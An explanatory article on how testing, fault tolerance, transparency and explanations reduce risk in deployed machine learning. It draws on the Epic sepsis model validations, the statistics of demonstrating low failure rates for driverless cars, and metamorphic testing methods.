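# How Testing, Fault-Tolerant Design, Transparency and Explanations Reduce Risk in Deployed Machine Learning

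## How deployed machine learning fails and what counts as lowering risk

In machine learning, a computer works out part of a program's behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use it to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, carmakers use it to recognise pedestrians, and software companies use it to run chatbots and agents (language models that act through tools such as web search). These systems make mistakes, some of which hurt people. Developers and regulators rely on four measures to limit the harm. They test a system extensively. They design it to tolerate faults, so that a single mistake need not cause an accident. They disclose how they built it and where they found it to fail. They also apply explanation methods, which try to show what an output depended on. How much these measures help depends on what goes wrong.

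### Learning from examples, without a specification

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. To train one to read chest X-rays, developers collect scans that doctors have labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". An algorithm runs the scans through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the finished model on labelled scans they kept out of training. The model becomes the ML component of a larger system, which also contains ordinary code, hardware and, usually, people who act on the output.

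A tester can check payroll software against a specification that gives the correct pay for any hours and rate. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for identifying pneumonia from pixels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, so developers estimate it from examples. Developers can still specify some requirements, such as a maximum steering angle that a car must never exceed, whatever the model outputs. But for the central task, a tester can only compare the model's outputs with a sample of right answers.

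*On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning systems as faulty "not by design, but by paradigm". A model with 99% accuracy gets 1% of inputs wrong even if its developers made no mistakes, and nobody knows beforehand which inputs those will be.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, using the standard definitions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour that reaches the outside world. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never become failures.

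A bug in Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 shows how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. Claude writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing from the likely ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault was in a shortcut operation for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results on one type of chip, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround that engineers had written for a different problem in December 2024 happened to hide the fault. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause, and the fault became active. The operation then sometimes dropped the most probable token (the error), and some users got worse answers (the failure). Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly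 because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so many errors did not cause failures and the fault was harder to find.

A fault in an ML component may have no single location. The defect that makes an X-ray model miss a case, for example, is spread across the model's parameters rather than contained in one line of code. The definitions from Avižienis and colleagues still apply, because they also count it as a failure when a system meets its written specification but the specification describes the job badly.

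### Reliability is not safety

Reliability, meaning that a component seldom fails, is different from safety, meaning that a system seldom hurts anyone. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, argues that engineers often treat the two as the same property and that they coincide only in special cases. Her best-known example is a pressure tank. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve that lets gas out early makes the tank safer without strengthening its walls.

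An accident can also happen when every component is working. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose control computer was programmed to sound an alarm and leave all settings unchanged if anything went wrong. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and just as it began to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at a trickle, so the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the atmosphere.

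Much of the work on making models more accurate, or more robust (able to keep performing acceptably when inputs change), tries to prevent the model from failing. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and asking what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong.

### The main kinds of failure

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The clearest figures come from hospital software. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first version. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not; a coin flip scores 0.5.) *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*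 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from outside hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the original model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor, and the labels Epic compared it with, may have contributed. Epic's index of general deterioration scored almost the same in outside hospitals (0.79) as in the company's own figures (0.80).

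A model's performance can drop over time, just as it can when the model moves to a different hospital. In *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection*, an electrocardiogram model's average score on the same kind of scale fell from 0.845 to 0.715 when its developers tested it on the most recent tenth of their data.

**Shortcut learning** means that a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned position instead of shape. As long as test pictures share the layout, a network that uses position can score as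 well as one that uses shape. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the film, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably accurate predictions. Such a shortcut is a dormant fault that distribution shift activates.

Newer systems still have this problem. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label on the factual questions. When they then added the tag to school arithmetic problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, up from 0.9% without the tag, while accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without). A test that scored only final answers would have missed almost all of this effect.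 The experiment was small and artificial, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is in commercial agents. Inspecting the training data may not reveal such shortcuts either. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines traces of JPEG compression that people mostly can't see but that act as shortcuts in large general-purpose image collections.

**Rare cases** are a problem because they barely affect average accuracy. Developers of driverless cars worry about sinkholes, odd road layouts and sculptures made of traffic lights. If one test image in 10,000 shows something like this and the model gets it wrong every time, average accuracy drops by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

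**Adversarial inputs** are inputs chosen to make a model fail. *Safety* reproduces a 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues, in which a few small stickers on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign. Even if such inputs are rare in normal use, an attacker can produce them at will, so their rarity doesn't make the model safe.

**Hardware faults** can make a good model produce wrong outputs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a processor producing wrong results with no sign of error from the hardware. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) reports a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for random bit flips. At the higher rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten faulty ones, each of which could serve wrong answers to thousands of users.

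The last kind of failure is **misuse of the output by people**. The usual worry is overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes the underlying habit, automation bias, as trusting AI results without enough scrutiny and despite contradictions. People also ignore output that is right. When Wong and colleagues set the second version of Epic's sepsis model to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, depending on the hospital. Staff who see that many false alarms may stop responding to the real ones.

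### Risk, and four ways to lower it

Risk combines the probability of a harmful failure with the severity of the harm, in the simplest version by multiplying them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model reads 100,000 scans a year and misses 50 cancers, and that each miss shortens the patient's life by two years on average. The expected loss is 100 years of life annually. A better model that halves the misses reduces the loss to 50 years. Keeping the old model but calling every patient back a few months later, so that each miss shortens life by only six months, reduces it to 25. But if radiologists trust the better model so much that they stop looking at the scans themselves, misses go undiscovered for longer. If each of the 25 misses then shortens life by five years, the loss is 125 years, more than with the old model, because failures are rarer but more severe, as in Leveson's example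 of the thicker wall.

Each of the four measures acts on this sum by its own route.

Testing lowers risk only if somebody uses the result to change the model, restrict where people may use it, or hold back its release. Yang and colleagues retrained their agent with a penalty for every needless tool call, and searches on the tagged arithmetic problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%. Testing had a more mixed effect on the sepsis model. Several outside validations found the first version poor, and in 2022 Epic released a revised one that addressed earlier criticisms. It beat the original at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But according to Epic, 95 organisations used the new version by August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one, whose patients had not yet got a better model as a result of the published tests.

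Fault tolerance limits the effects of a model's mistakes without reducing their number. Myllyaho and colleagues describe it as detecting errors and stopping them from spreading into failures. Two examples are a hard cap on a car's speed and steering angle, and the recall appointment described above.

Transparency reduces risk only if outsiders have enough access to find a fault and the developer then repairs it. Epic had stated a performance range, which gave Patel and colleagues a claim to check. Reports of odd answers from Claude's users helped Anthropic's engineers narrow down their bugs. Access is often the obstacle, because developers often keep proprietary control over key information, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes.

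Explanations are the least direct way to lower risk. If an explanation method had highlighted the metal token on those chest X-rays, a developer might have noticed that the classifier was relying on which hospital took the image rather than on the lungs. For that to happen, the explanation must be faithful (correctly describing what the output depended on), and somebody must look at it, recognise the mistake and act on it. A plausible but wrong explanation could even increase overreliance.

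### What counts as evidence

An argument from mechanism is the weakest support for any of these measures. It gives a reason why a measure should work, for instance that two models trained on different data should seldom make the same mistake, but nobody has tested whether it does. A laboratory result is better because somebody has tested the measure, if only on a benchmark or in a simulation. An observational comparison looks at cases with and without the measure under real operating conditions, meaning the places, users and inputs that the developers had in mind, but the cases may differ in other ways too. A randomised trial removes most of that doubt by assigning the measure at random.

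Medicine ranks evidence in much the same order. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, 2011) places systematic reviews of randomised trials first, individual randomised trials next, and reasoning from mechanism last. It also lets readers mark a study down for being indirect. This weakness is common in machine learning, for example when a study reports a benchmark score but the question is about injuries.

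A record from use, such as the crash statistics of driverless cars, is harder to rank. It is the best evidence of how often a system harms people, because it measures the harm directly. But it is no better than an observational comparison for judging whether a particular safeguard reduced that harm, and it is worse if there is no fair comparison group.

Little evidence isolates the effect of a single measure, and the sepsis study shows one reason. Both versions of the model scored the same patients, which makes the comparison a good one. But Epic changed the type of algorithm, addressed earlier criticisms of its method and let each hospital tune the model on its own records, all in the same release, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. The study also measured how well the model ranked patients, not whether fewer of them died.

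It is also hard to measure whether a safeguard reduces rare harms. If a system causes harm once in 100,000 uses, a randomised trial with the conventional statistical settings would need nearly five million uses in each group to detect that a safeguard had halved the rate. Few developers will run a trial that large, and fewer will switch off a safeguard they believe in to create a control group. Even where a safeguard is in place, often nobody reports its effect. Myllyaho and colleagues found papers that mentioned a fault-tolerance measure in a single sentence and never returned to it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications.

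## How many tests a claim about failure rates needs

A model that passes 3,000 test cases without a failure may still fail sometimes. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 cases would pass the same test about three times out of four. But the result does rule out high failure rates, and a short calculation gives the upper limit.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on any one case with probability p, and the cases are independent, it gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300. So 300 cases without a failure are fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

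Testers usually want 95% confidence. This means choosing n so that a model with a failure rate of p or worse would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

This is the rule of three. If n cases produce no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so the 3,000 cases without a failure support a claim of below about 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

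A test with "95% confidence" lets a bad model pass about 5% of the time. This does not mean that a model which passes has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how many models were bad to begin with. If a company built 100 models that all failed exactly once in 1,000 cases, about five would pass the test, and those five would be no better than the rest.

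Most models make too many mistakes to get through 3,000 cases without one, so the rule is most useful for a narrower event, such as a crash. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if there is one failure and 6.3 if there are two. Testers should choose the number of cases beforehand. If they instead stop at 3,000 cases when there are no failures and continue to about 4,700 when there is one, a model that fails once in 1,000 cases has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

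### Applying the rule to driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, contains this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time, though the project has since become Waymo and driven far more. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimates that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, but they would be on public roads before anyone knew how safe they were.

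The totals are much larger if deaths occur, or if the aim is to show that the cars are better than human drivers. These are the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, all at 95% confidence:

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
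| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much higher than the first because the precision of a measured rate depends on the number of failures, not the number of miles. Measuring a rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, and at the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

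Showing superiority is hard because chance variation can easily hide a small difference. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer. The death rate from human driving also changes over time, and in the US it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

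A test fleet can therefore drive enough miles to measure crash rates, but usually not death rates. Using crash rates to estimate death rates assumes that the same share of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. A car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed would look safer than it is.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

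Aviation engineers met this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

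In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would take, on average, over a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would only reduce this to 114 years.

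They also considered whether testers could take a shortcut by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But bugs get harder to find as a program improves, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

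Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, which is far from showing that the program will last a million. To give it a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after such a short test, the observer must have given it almost that chance before the test, so nearly all of the confidence comes from something other than the test.

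The developer's track record doesn't make up for too few tests either. If a development method has produced a good enough system in all ten of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate for software depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although people have often cited them for one. Many uses of machine learning can tolerate much higher failure rates than aviation can. Where one failure in 1,000 is tolerable, a few thousand labelled cases may be enough to support the claim.

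### Adding evidence from before the test

Counting other evidence, such as simulations or checks on the design, can reduce the number of tests needed. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the tests have produced no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

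Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this difficulty. The assessor states only part of a prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a test with no deaths, this worst prior gives a 90% probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and a 10% probability that it is very slightly worse than one.

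The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car and needs 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. The test must improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the test must improve the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

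The saving depends entirely on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, that is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. Without such a system, it is hard to see what would justify such high confidence in a car driven by learned software.

The method also requires a great deal of driving once people have died. Suppose a fleet has had 43 deaths and its developer wants to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. A Bayesian calculation that starts by assuming all failure rates are equally likely requires 6.4 billion miles, and the conservative one requires 79 billion.

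### Testing rare situations on purpose

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can also save effort by concentrating on the dangerous ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000. If a car handles 3,000 simulated versions of this event without a failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 such events. These failures would then occur on fewer than 1 in 10 million trips overall. Showing this without simulation would take about 30 million ordinary trips.

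This works only if the testers know how often the event happens and the simulation is realistic. It also misses dangers that nobody thought to simulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that scenario testing still lacks a firm statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and estimating how much risk remains.

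Testers can also run tests faster than real time, which Butler and Finelli found can help a great deal with slow systems. If a system makes one decision a day and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, even the aviation requirement takes only 1.3 years of testing. But a flight-control computer already makes ten or more decisions a second, so this approach saves little time. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

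### Separate estimates for each situation

A single failure rate can hide large differences between situations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing the operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, at night", and counting successes and failures separately for each. It then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

They tried the method on an object detector and a large set of driving images. The detector found 65% of the people in the images, both overall and in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even the top of that range is well below 65%. Because those 22 cases were among more than 24,000, they had almost no effect on the overall figure.

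CUBICS also shows when an estimate rests on little data. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which gives 25% for the foggy images (6 out of 24). The detector missed the only truck that appeared on a foggy night, and instead of a success rate of zero there, CUBICS estimates one in three, with a high uncertainty score. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, they got the same average as from simple pooling, but with 15 to 25 times the uncertainty.

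CUBICS shows developers where to test more, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every one would take about 177 million tests without a failure. CUBICS assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and gives old data the same weight as new, so it can overstate the certainty of its estimates when a model's performance has drifted. It also cannot account for situations left out of the analysis.

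### What the calculation assumes

**The cases must be independent.** At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover 100 seconds of driving, perhaps on one street in one kind of weather. A model that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next, so these frames provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Failures can also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independence and finds that several failures in a row require more testing afterward than the same number spread out.

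**Testers must use a representative sample of the cases the model will handle in deployment.** Three thousand cases without a failure at one hospital support a claim about the failure rate at that hospital only. Distribution shift can make the rate at another hospital quite different, and testing more cases at the first hospital doesn't help estimate it.

**Test results must be judged reliably.** If reviewers overlook half of all failures, 3,000 cases with no reported failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. If they wrongly mark one correct answer in 1,000 as a failure, even a perfect model will appear to fail about three times in 3,000 cases. Faster computers have made this problem more important. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that developers could simulate enormous numbers of tests, so doubts about the test software and the judging may limit confidence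 more than the number of cases does.

Sometimes testers can't observe whether a system acted correctly. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the monitor may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. Someone has to judge what would have happened without the braking, and that judgement may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that these judgements are correct.

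They also show that vague records can make a system look better than it is. Their monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. In one example, an assessor sees a single failure after a long clean run. A finite number of further clean decisions restores the assessor's confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred. But if the log also records which kind of failure it was, an assessor with the same prior beliefs can never regain that confidence, because those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor almost never fails in that way. Regaining confidence becomes possible again if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure.

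### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. The problem is worse for machine learning because retraining can change all of a model's parameters at once, whereas an engineer who changes one line of ordinary code can sometimes show that the rest of the program is unaffected.

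If a developer discards all earlier evidence at each update, frequent updates make some claims impossible to support. The fleet of 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined drives about 1.8 million miles a month. With monthly updates, each version could drive the 1.6 million miles needed to support the claim about crashes, but not the 3.9 million needed for the claim about injuries, let alone the number needed for the claim about deaths.

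Keeping all the old evidence is risky too, since the new version may be worse. For a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse. It needs none if the assessor is certain, about 19 million at 99% confidence, and about 170 million at 80%. The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version's design but has only a comparison for the new one.

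New operating conditions raise the same problem even if the software doesn't change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of keeping or discarding all the old evidence. In their example, a car has driven through the winter without a failure and now has to drive in summer. Even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones.

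Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose continuously recalculating confidence from a recent window of operation. Confidence rises slowly while nothing goes wrong and drops promptly after a violation. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a system that detects traffic cones. The results are no longer exact Bayesian probabilities, which they accept in exchange for a faster response to safety problems.

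## Testing on ordinary and changed conditions before release

The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Suppose a company wants to release a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. Before release, it must decide where it wants the model to work, test the model on photographs typical of those places, and look for faults that such photographs would not reveal.

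### Stating the operating conditions

The company starts by listing the operating conditions. For the eye model, these might be adults with diabetes, four named types of camera, and clinics where a nurse takes the photographs. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning developers mostly assume that the data already exist, whereas safety engineers first specify the data they need. If the company has no photographs from the fourth camera, the list helps it notice the gap, and it can collect some or tell clinics not to use that camera.

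Test conditions can exclude many of the people a system is meant to serve. Epic's guidelines for the second version of its sepsis model exclude risk scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no complete blood count is available yet. When Wong and colleagues applied this rule, they had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Those patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, so the model could not have given a usable warning, and its published performance results do not cover them.

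A model must also meet the needs of the system around it, such as answering quickly enough. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 22 practitioners about which properties they test or should test. Accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, while speed and bias made up about 6% each. The sample is small, but Lewis and colleagues plausibly explain the focus on accuracy by noting that organisations often don't tell model developers what the wider system needs.

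### Holding out data

The company then divides its photographs into three parts. It trains the model on one part, uses another to compare versions and choose settings, and keeps the last for a final test. Held-out testing takes few resources and can reveal when a model has memorised its training examples.

Testing on held-out data gives false assurance if information leaks between the training and test data. If a photograph of a patient's left eye is in the training data and one of the right eye is in the test data, the model may do well by recognising features of that patient, so developers should split the data by patient instead of by photograph. They should also test on the most recent data, because a random split mixes old and new cases and hides any decline over time.

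Using the test set repeatedly causes a subtler leak. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 test photographs, the best will score nearly 92% on average, just by luck. A company that picks this version and reports its score overstates its accuracy, even though nobody trained on the test data.

According to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, even a clean held-out test only indicates a model's average performance on future data from the same distribution as the training data. It doesn't show how well the model will perform for particular groups of patients or at new hospitals.

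### Checking subgroups

Testers can find groups for which a model works badly by splitting the test set by a feature, such as age or camera type, and calculating a score for each part. Wong and colleagues did this for the second sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no group for which it was disproportionately better or worse once they accounted for how common sepsis was in each.

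Such checks are unreliable for small groups, as with the foggy driving images. When D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that classifies skin conditions, they had only 109 images of one of the darker skin types. Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a model is equally good for 20 groups and the tester uses the usual 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. A surprising result for one group is therefore a reason to collect more data on that group before acting on the result.

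Testers can only check groups they have labels for, and the overall average depends on how many cases of each kind the test set contains. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes removing overly similar questions from benchmarks. Scores barely changed on benchmarks that already covered their topics evenly but shifted significantly on uneven ones. The models stayed the same, so the shift came entirely from the mix of questions.

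### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a site or period that its developers did not use to build it. The best-known example is a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) studied 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays in the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%), using surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes combined with clinical signs.

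The model's AUROC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, about 12% of the patients it flagged, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. Staff had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught, and those are the cases where an alert could have helped most.

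In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore partly predicting what doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

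A held-out test that used the same billing codes and start times could not have revealed the problem, however carefully Epic had split its data, because the test labels would have had the same flaw as the training labels. The outside researchers found it because they chose their own definition of the outcome.

Later studies found large differences between hospitals, even within one organisation. The lowest and highest scores that Patel and colleagues collected for the first version both came from one network of nine hospitals. The two lowest scores were from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 4% to 8% at the other seven. Patel and colleagues also found that other Epic models scored lower in outside hospitals than in the company's own figures. The end-of-life index scored 0.76 against 0.89, and the model for missed appointments scored 0.62 against 0.77.

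The second version did much better. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, its AUROC at the four health systems was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The second version's results roughly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But each health system had first adjusted the new model to its own historical records, so the results don't apply to hospitals that skip this step. The health systems also needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's setting.

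The AUROC also depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per prediction. The figures of 0.82 to 0.92 measure how well the model separated patients who developed sepsis at some point in their stay from those who didn't. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most earlier studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively.

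One weakness of the 2026 study is that the model was already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

### Testing how outputs change

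All the tests so far need somebody to supply the right answers, which is slow and expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids this by changing the input in a known way and checking how the model's output changes.

Suppose a model chooses a steering angle from a picture of the road. Darkening the picture slightly doesn't change where the road goes, so the tester requires the model's angles for the two pictures to be within 2 degrees of each other. If the model steers 12 degrees left on the original, then 11 degrees left on the darker picture passes, but 5 degrees right fails because the difference is 17 degrees. The tester doesn't need to know the correct angle, because when the two angles differ this much, at least one must be wrong. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found such a fault in a model from Nvidia's self-driving platform. The model correctly turned left on one picture but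 turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Other changes should alter the output predictably. If the tester mirrors a picture of an empty road, a steering angle of 12 degrees left should become roughly 12 degrees right. This doesn't hold if the picture contains lane markings or signs that mean something different when mirrored, and a tester who overlooks this will report faults that don't exist. A model that always steers straight ahead passes both the darkening test and the mirroring test on every picture, so testers also need tests with known answers.

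Metamorphic tests are also useful for checking suspected shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A tester who suspected this could add ink to pictures of harmless moles and see whether the model's output changed.

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, organises such tests for language software. Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Some tests are simple cases with known answers, such as "The food was not good", which the model should classify as negative. Others require the output to stay the same after a change, such as replacing one city's name with another. A third type restricts the direction in which the output can change. For example, adding "I hated the service" should not make the output more positive. The tester arranges the tests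 in a grid, with abilities such as handling negation in the rows and the types of test in the columns, and generates many sentences for each cell from templates.

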